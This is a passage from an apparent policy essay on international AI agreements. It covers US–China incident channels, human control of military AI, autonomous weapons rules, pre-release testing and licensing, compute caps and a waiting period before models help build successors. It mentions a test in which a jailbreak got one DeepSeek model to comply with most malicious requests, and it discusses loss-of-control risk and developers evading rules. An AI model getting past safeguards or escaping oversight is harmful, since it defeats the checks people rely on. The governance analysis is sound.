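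The record of calls between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a favour it can withdraw during a dispute, when an incident channel is most needed.

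A binding agreement would make such a refusal a breach, but it could not force anyone to answer. Regular use of the line may help more. Operators on the Washington–Moscow link sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so each side knew the machines worked and someone was there. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need it.

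### Keeping humans in military decisions

On the American side, Bessent said the day after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways in the same sentence, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks out a single truck, while the second might cover only the start of a large attack.

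The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xiong reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but mentions no military pledge. Without a joint text, nobody outside the meeting can tell whether Beijing accepted the wide version, the narrow one or only the general principle. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

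President Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower and clearer statement earlier, when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022 without waiting for China or Russia.

A nuclear power gains from a ban on automatic retaliation even if its rivals ignore the ban, because a machine that can retaliate against a false alarm endangers the country that owns it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

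On an ordinary battlefield, though, a drone that needs an operator's approval is useless once the enemy jams its radio signal, while one that chooses its own target can keep going. An army that keeps humans in every decision may therefore lose to one that does not, so it has a reason to insist that its rivals accept the same rule.

Other countries would struggle to detect a breach of either promise. A software update can, within hours, let the same drone act without the operator's approval it previously required. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and no government will let a rival inspect them to confirm that a person has the final say.

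Human involvement can also provide almost no protection. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an enemy missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification. Because a human was involved, the shooting would have satisfied Bessent's wording. A binding text could require more, for example that the person has enough time and information to refuse and that the military keeps a record of the decision. Investigators could use such records after an accident, even if no one could verify compliance beforehand.

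### Rules on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The agreement followed 13 years of talks, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

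The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a strong text. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs got around this by negotiating their own treaties outside the convention, in 1997 and 2008. Those treaties set much stricter rules, but the United States, Russia and China did not join them.

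How a treaty defines the weapons it bans may matter as much as whether it is legally binding. China has long said that it supports a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it has defined them as lethal systems that work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so even a fully binding treaty that used this definition could leave nearly every real drone programme unrestricted.

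Members of the same convention have banned one weapon before armies used it widely. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States and China both later joined the ban. But blinding lasers had limited military value, and doctors could have recognised the injuries. Autonomous drones are already valuable to armies, and doctors cannot tell from a victim's wounds whether a person approved the strike.

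### AI help with biological weapons

Amodei ranks a ban on AI help with biological weapons first among agreements that rivals might accept. China may be open to such a ban. During his September visit, Xi proposed that China and the United States "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Biological weapons are an obvious example of misuse, though Xi's phrase was general.

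Much of such a ban already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop biological agents for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes agents designed by an AI model. Members must also prevent anyone on their territory from making such weapons. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all UN members, including those outside the convention, to outlaw the manufacture of such weapons by terrorists and other private groups, and to outlaw helping them.

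These rules have gaps when the help comes from a company that means no harm. Suppose a developer in one country publishes a model's weights, and a terrorist group in another uses the model to make a virus more contagious. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on assistance mentions only help to states, groups of states and international organisations, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids helping "anyone". Resolution 1540 covers help to terrorists, but a criminal law passed to carry it out would normally punish only those who helped on purpose, and this developer was careless at worst. Neither convention requires companies to check whether their models can give such help, or to block it if they can.

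A country can close much of this gap at home and gain from doing so, because an attack planned with a domestic chatbot may well happen there. But filters on American models do little against a terrorist who can download an equally capable foreign one. The protection depends on the least careful developer whose model is capable enough to help plan an attack, which is the strongest argument for a common rule.

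Outsiders can detect at least some breaches. Anyone can question a public model, and researchers can study published weights without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A similar test could cover biology, which these requests did not specifically address. But outsiders cannot question a private model in a military laboratory.

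A new binding text would therefore do most good if it covered safeguards on models that the public can use or download. It could require governments to make developers test, before release, whether their models give dangerous biological help, and to keep models that fail off the market. The Security Council imposed obligations on all countries at once in 2004, and could do so again with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Lewis's doubts about a new agreement are more persuasive for secret state programmes, which would be no easier to check than they are under the 1972 convention.

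### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Supporters of these measures hope that regular contact between officials will make harder agreements easier to reach. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts agreed in September as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Cold War history gives this hope some support. The superpowers signed the hotline memorandum less than two months before the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement the day before their first treaty limiting missile defences.

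The timing does not show that the smaller deals caused the larger ones. Relations were improving in 1963 and 1972, which would have made all of these agreements easier to reach. The two countries became better at avoiding an accidental war, but the hotline did not slow the growth of their nuclear arsenals. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 warheads when the hotline opened and around 40,000 in 1986.

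A more serious worry is that leaders will use small agreements to avoid large ones. A president who can point to a hotline may feel less pressure to negotiate anything harder. Bessent called the military understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, and in the same interview argued that American laboratories must keep their lead over China. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said on the day he met Xi that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

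But dropping the channel would not bring a speed limit any closer, and an unexplained attack by an AI agent could make one much harder to negotiate. That alone makes the channel worth having, as long as nobody counts it as a limit on development. It may also build trust, depending on what the two governments report through it. If one reported an accident that the other would never have discovered, that would be a better reason for trust than any summit statement, because a government concerned only with avoiding retaliation would have kept quiet.

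## Shared testing and licensing of new models

A testing rule is meant to catch a dangerous model before something goes wrong, whereas governments use an incident channel afterward. The rule forbids a developer to release a new model or train it further until it has passed certain safety tests. A licensing rule also requires a permit, which the government can refuse or withdraw. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under both kinds of rules.

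### What a testing rule has to settle

Amodei proposed a testing rule for the United States in June 2026, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A compute threshold would determine which models need testing. A qualified third party would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release.

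Congress was soon discussing similar powers. Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). OpenAI asked for mandatory tests before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company, in certain emergencies, to shut down a model already in use, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

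There is no agreement on the threshold. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds for international agreements ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster would reach the lowest in 25 seconds and the highest in about three days. Frontier companies would need a test under any of these thresholds, so the choice mainly determines how many smaller developers would need one too. The threshold also needs regular revision, because better training methods keep making the same amount of compute more dangerous. One proposal is to revise it every couple of months, which is a good reason to let an agency set it.

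Deciding what counts as failing is harder. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the result. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the harmless ones. The test would miss two dangerous models, and nine of the 17 models it blocked would be harmless. The developers of those nine will object strongly.

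Scholefield and colleagues describe a dispute over the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade any policymaker of the danger, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make the developer prove that its model is safe, although they accept that nobody can yet do this fully. When the evidence is unclear, Righetti's approach would allow the model, while Miotti and Wasil's would block it.

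Testing a model before release is also too late if the model has already helped build its successor. A rule that covers further training can catch such a model, but testers then have to work inside the laboratory while the model is still changing.

### A model that fails in one country

Suppose a developer in country A wants to release a new model. Testers find that it can guide a beginner through most of the work of making a dangerous virus, and A's regulator blocks the release. The developer also has a data centre in country B, which requires no tests.

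A's rule protects A's residents even if B never adopts it. The developer cannot sell them the model, and A's hospitals and banks won't build it into their systems. The rule also keeps out dangerous models from foreign companies. If A is a large market, the developer will probably fix the model rather than lose its customers there, and people in B may benefit too, as they can from the EU's rules.

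But the developer can also move. If the model's weights take up two terabytes, the developer can copy them to B in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The developer can then release the model in B, where a terrorist can use it to make a virus that spreads to A. The developer can also keep the model private and use it to train the next one.

A could forbid the developer to export the weights. The United States published such a control in January 2025, for unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but dropped it in May before companies had to comply. Even under a strict export ban, a developer that expected its next model to fail testing could train it in B from the start, and A would need B's help to prevent that.

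### Accepting each other's tests

In a mutual recognition agreement, each country accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. The United States and the EU have such an agreement for inspections of drug factories, though each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

AI developers would like shared testing because it would save them from repeating tests, and governments may have no alternative to it. The most revealing tests need access to a model's internals, which a country may allow only its own institute. Other countries would then have to rely on that institute's findings. The American and British institutes have already tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

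Mutual recognition would be of limited help in restraining a model that A has blocked. If B has no tests, A has nothing to recognise. If B introduces tests and joins the agreement, the developer can apply there after failing in A. If the model passes, A may have to admit it because B has certified it, which would leave A worse off than if it had acted alone.

This can happen even if both countries test honestly. Suppose three countries recognise each other's results, and each country's test independently catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. A developer that can try all three and needs only one pass has a 49% chance of getting a dangerous model approved, compared with 20% if it has a single attempt. Requiring the model to pass all three tests would cut the chance to 0.8%, but if each test wrongly failed 10% of harmless models, 27% of them would fail at least one. A sensible agreement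 would therefore require developers to disclose every failed test, and let any member refuse a model that had failed elsewhere.

Countries also need to know that a foreign laboratory is competent. In many industries, national accreditation bodies check the laboratories, and two international networks, IAF and ILAC, arrange for these bodies to trust each other's work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends extending these networks to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already counts membership in them when rating countries on cross-border cooperation. Accreditation can show that a laboratory runs a test properly, but competent laboratories may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

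Trust can also break down quickly. Regulators around the world had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash and the EU the day after that, both before the FAA did. The EU then did its own review before letting the plane fly again. An agreement on AI tests would similarly need to let regulators stop relying on each other's results, so a political agreement between regulators may serve better than a treaty that is hard to suspend.

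### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization to certify countries that had written the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would continue to inspect the companies. Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

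As an example of a standard, they suggested three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and another to operate as a company that trains such models. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. Its members can act on its standards, though ICAO itself cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own checks on how other countries supervise their airlines and can keep those airlines out of the United States. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could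 not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

The other model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It checks countries against 40 recommendations and assesses whether their laws work in practice. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey" or "black" list, and banks elsewhere treat business with them more cautiously.

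Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that such pressure can change laws, but they admit that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure. They also report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better engines and navigation must account for much of that improvement.

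Certification would give country B a reason to introduce its own licences. The developer could still release its blocked model there, but certified countries would not admit the model or products made with it, and B's data centres would struggle to buy new chips. If B lacked the experts to inspect its companies, the international organisation could offer to do it.

Members might be tempted to keep trading with B anyway. Under the strictest version of the plan, a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified, so a member that makes an exception for B risks losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that this could backfire, since if one large market leaves, others might follow.

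The plan works best if B is small. If B were China or the United States, the other members would have to give up a lot of trade to punish it. The import ban has also become harder to apply since 2023, because AI now writes much of the world's new software, and a ban on everything with uncertified AI in its supply chain could affect cars, phones and most machines.

Many countries would also have little to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on its findings. The other ten bodies can report that a model is dangerous but must rely on someone else to stop it.

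Certification doesn't strictly need a treaty, because each country restricts trade under its own law. Of the two precedents, the FATF has no founding treaty, while ICAO rests on the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes going further and eventually letting international auditors run tests inside members' data centres. Governments would probably want a treaty to set out what those auditors may see.

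### A treaty that pauses dangerous models

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would bind its members to a common rule with a compute threshold. The members' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. They could also add other measures. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would make no exception for an international research laboratory.

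Public bodies with access to a model's internals would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security against theft and its management of risks, including whether its staff take safety seriously. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses.

The treaty is conditional because it does not stop anyone from training a large model that passes the institutes' tests. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk that a model will escape human control, malfunction in some other way or help criminals, the member states must ensure that its development pauses.

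This could make the treaty acceptable to governments that disagree about the danger. A government that thinks disaster is unlikely should expect few pauses, so it gives up little by signing. But the disagreement may return when the first model fails its tests. The proposal doesn't give a number for "unacceptable", but it suggests the institutes could ask developers to show that risks stay below a set level. American nuclear regulators do something like this, with a target of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core.

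The proposal also does not settle what happens if the institutes disagree. If a majority can order a pause, foreign governments can stop an American model, but if every institute has to agree, the developer's own country can prevent any pause. Under the proposal, the institutes should be convinced that a model is safe enough, and a pause follows if they find it is not. This may leave it unclear whether a pause follows when they are unsure.

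If A and B were both members, the developer could not escape by moving, because once the institutes had found the risk unacceptable, B would have to keep the developer from continuing its work there, even in private. This is a clear advantage over certification, which mostly covers what a company sells. If B had not joined, the developer could still move there. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining, but include neither in their list of provisions. They insist that the treaty needs both the United States and China.

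The Existential Risk Observatory has acknowledged that its proposal leaves out other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the geopolitical effects of a superintelligence that obeys its owner. A test for loss of control would not stop a model that works as its government intends.

### Starting with a framework convention

Governments that cannot yet agree on a threshold could start with a framework convention that sets broad duties and leave testing to a later protocol. Such conventions usually create a regular conference where members negotiate the protocols.

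Villalobos and Maas see several advantages in starting with a general treaty and adding detailed rules later. Without a general treaty, the United States and its allies might write one set of rules while China and a group of developing countries write another. Vague duties are easier for both sides to accept, and members can still adopt stricter rules at home. Waiting to set the details also gives governments time to learn which tests work before they write them into a treaty, which may be very hard to amend.

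The main drawback of a framework convention is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. Eleven years before these AI proposals, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A framework convention can also be a sign that governments are deadlocked, in which case the protocol will be just as hard to negotiate. Until there is a protocol, some members may do only the vague minimum that the convention requires.

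The treaties to protect the ozone layer went much faster. The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, four months after its parent convention. A few chemical companies made most of the harmful gases, substitutes were being developed, and American producers wanted foreign rivals to face the same rules. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, some of which want common rules, but they have no harmless substitute to sell. The protocol also lets a large enough majority of its members tighten the limits on gases it already covers, and the change binds all members without a new treaty. Members of an AI treaty could revise a compute threshold in the same way.

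With only a framework convention, country B might have to "take measures" against dangerous models, but it could claim that a voluntary code was enough, and the developer could still release its model there. A testing protocol would help only if B joined it separately. The Council of Europe's convention would not solve the problem either. Villalobos and Maas criticise its exceptions for private companies, national security and activities before deployment, and the tests would take place before deployment.

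To reduce the delay, they would list the protocols in the convention itself, with deadlines, and let the conference develop ways to check compliance without a further treaty. A duty to test whether new models can help with biological weapons would be an obvious candidate for the firm duties they want in the first text.

### Secret tests and captured testers

A test is easy to pass if the developer can train its model on the answers, so testers must keep many of the questions secret. Some questions about weapons would also be dangerous to publish. But if country A won't show country B its test, B cannot tell whether A blocked a foreign model for safety or to protect its own companies. To address this, testers from both countries could put their own questions to the same model and exchange only the scores.

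Developers also have secrets, which foreign inspectors might take back to their own countries. In the plan by Trager and colleagues, national regulators act as a "firewall" because they inspect the companies, while the international organisation inspects only the regulators. The organisation may still need sensitive information to write good standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when it began to use intelligence from its members. It restricted the material to a few staff, who signed confidentiality agreements. This led governments to share more, but some governments will probably refuse to reveal an AI breakthrough whatever the safeguards.

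Another worry is that companies will control their testers. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, just as most aircraft engineers work for manufacturers. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Private testers have a further reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top ratings to many risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the testers itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

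Large companies may also support tests that their smaller rivals cannot afford. *Position* (2026), which favours common technical standards, warns that they can become trade barriers when established companies shape them. Requiring tests only above a high compute threshold makes it less likely that smaller rivals will be shut out, since a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for a test.

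### Sinking to the lowest standard

A standard that every country must accept may be weak, and countries may compete for developers by making their tests easier. Shipping has had similar competition for decades, because shipowners can register their vessels in countries with looser rules. Ports limit the damage by inspecting foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones.

If the international standard for AI models were a minimum, each country's regulator could demand more before admitting a model. Mutual recognition makes this harder because it is meant to avoid extra tests, so a country has to choose between cheaper testing and control over its own standard. Trager and colleagues suggest that allies could agree on stricter rules among themselves while a wider group accepts the minimum. That would protect the allies' markets, but a developer could still work under the weaker rules elsewhere.

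### Models that anyone can download

None of these arrangements can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, so a test can prevent the harm only if it is done before publication.

That test also has to be tougher than the one for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, often very cheaply. Testers should therefore do the same and judge the model by what it can do afterwards. A model that passed only because it refused to answer dangerous questions could be safe enough to offer as an online service and still too dangerous to publish.

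Even then, a developer in a country outside the rule can publish a model that A would have blocked. As training gets cheaper, more developers in more countries will be able to do this. Testing can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, giving hospitals and software companies time to prepare, but it cannot keep the ability rare permanently.

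## Limits on training and on the pace of self-improvement

A safety test stops only the models that fail it. A cap on training keeps developers from building the largest models, a pause stops development entirely, and a speed limit delays a new model even after it has passed every test. These measures would slow AI development the most, and a country would also lose the most by adopting them alone.

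### How a compute cap works

A compute cap forbids training runs above a fixed number of operations. A regulator can check a planned run against the cap with the calculation from the first section:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation, the share of capacity used, is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, they perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

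A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about seven hours on 100,000 chips and about five years on 16. A developer with a frontier-sized data centre could therefore break a cap set at that level overnight, before anyone outside noticed. So a cap works only if governments also know who has large clusters of chips.

A country could write a cap on training into its own law, but others might soon overtake it. The Sanders–Casar bill would do something similar by pausing training above 10^25 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore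 proposes a global cap.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They drafted a complete agreement, led by the United States and China, with these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
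- A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training methods from an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

The cap was below the frontier even in 2025, when 50 to 100 models had exceeded it. The 100,000-chip run in the first section's example would be 350 times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they wanted to leave some room for better algorithms. People could keep using existing models, but further training would have a separate limit because anyone can download the weights of many of these models and try to improve them.

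The draft also requires governments to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full capacity, take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster below the limit would be too slow to break the cap. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The international technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

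The US and Chinese governments could each veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, its director could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

### Why the draft bans some research

A cap on compute alone would not work for long, because researchers keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today could be matched in a little over four years with 10^22 FLOP, a training run small enough to need no permission. If AI agents doubled the speed of this research, the requirement would fall ninefold each year, and the same reduction would take about two years.

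Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make an existing compute cap obsolete with almost no warning.

The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Governments would have to monitor some of this research and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, could continue.

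A ban on publishing AI algorithms would be hard to adopt even in one country. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. Such a ban would raise the same question and affect many more people.

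The draft's limits apply mainly to training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do this, governments would also need to control how people used them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Such models now exist, and a cap on training would not stop people from running them. They could search for better algorithms continuously unless governments also enforced the research ban against AI agents.

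### How the limits would begin and end

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and sketch a possible six-stage path. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration that bans some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Then they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check compliance.

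The agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth stage would solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the last would build it safely. The incident channel of September 2026 covers a small part of the second stage, but neither country has promised to announce its training runs.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest, without settling the details, that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had solved problems for years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Lifting it would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop AI further. Because major changes need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, either could keep the limits in place by refusing to accept the evidence that these conditions had been met. That might suit a country that expected to lose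 the race that followed.

An earlier draft treaty, in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets the same cap of 10^24 FLOP but is stricter about existing models. It bans possessing or using models above the cap, as well as training new ones, so OpenAI would probably have had to withdraw GPT-4, which it had released in March 2023. Each country would regulate its own developers' training runs between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, without foreign inspectors approving each one.

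Under Miotti's treaty, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects them to lower as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, they would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP within three years. Each cut would affect more universities and small companies, so the treaty would become harder to defend over time. Unlike Miotti's treaty, the 2025 draft contains a research ban, which is meant to avoid this problem but would restrict what people may study.

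The 2023 treaty also leaves much more to be decided later. Members would promise to negotiate "in good faith" on creating an agency to enforce it. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues settle more of this in advance, which makes their text more useful to negotiators but gives governments more to object to.

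### A waiting period before a model may help build the next

Amodei's speed limit would let developers train models of any size. It is based on the idea that self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and this worries few people. At the other extreme, a model would design and train its successor without human help, which had not happened by June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. A ban on self-improvement has to draw a line between the two. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty by allowing all such uses after a delay.

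Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a company finished training its fifth model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would mean that its researchers had to use the fourth model, not the fifth, to help build the sixth until 30 April. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

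Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison works fairly well because a fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If a company trains a new model every six months, a 60-day wait covers a third of that time. If AI shortened the cycle to two months, each new model would become available for research only when the next one was finished.

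### How much time a speed limit would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule and found that it would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is shorter than the six 60-day waits combined, which total nearly a year, because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

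Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland also assumes, generously, that every small improvement has to wait.

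On these estimates, the wait would have to be much longer to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Delaying only one stage of training has even less effect. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

Another kind of speed limit caps the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that spends 64% of its computing power on this work. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of self-improvement by a year.

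Limiting the share of compute used for research could plausibly slow AI progress a lot. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) treats progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. By this formula, if labour stays the same and research compute falls from 64% to 15% of total compute, progress slows to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its previous speed. It would probably slow further, because AI agents do much of the labour and also need compute.

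A cap on research compute slows progress immediately, while a waiting period before deployment matters more once AI does most of the research. Two AI Futures researchers would therefore ideally use both (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would impose both from April 2027 on companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the cap blank, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Because several of the leading companies are based in California, one state acting alone could slow much of frontier AI development.

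### What it costs to slow down alone

Amodei claims that going "somewhat fast" instead of "extremely fast" gives up little advantage. If China did not slow down at all, a delay of two to five months would use up between a sixth and five-sixths of an American lead of six to twelve months, so whether the loss is small depends on how long the lead really is.

The loss could be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less capable models to copy or steal. This is a reason for the United States to adopt the rule alone first and extend it to other countries later.

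In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the main American advantage over China is having nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. By Tadepalli's formula, a country with nine times the compute and equal labour progresses 2.7 times as fast, so the United States could slow to half speed and still improve its models faster than China. But American compute is split among several companies, while China might pool its own. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

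A country that capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP on its own would still fall too far behind. DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train V3, which it published in December 2024, so if only the United States adopted the cap, American developers could not match the training compute of a two-year-old Chinese model.

The missile treaties in Amodei's comparison also show how parties can get around a limit. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Both then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing under the limit. Developers under a waiting period could similarly make up some of the lost speed by running more copies of the older model.

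### What two countries would have to measure

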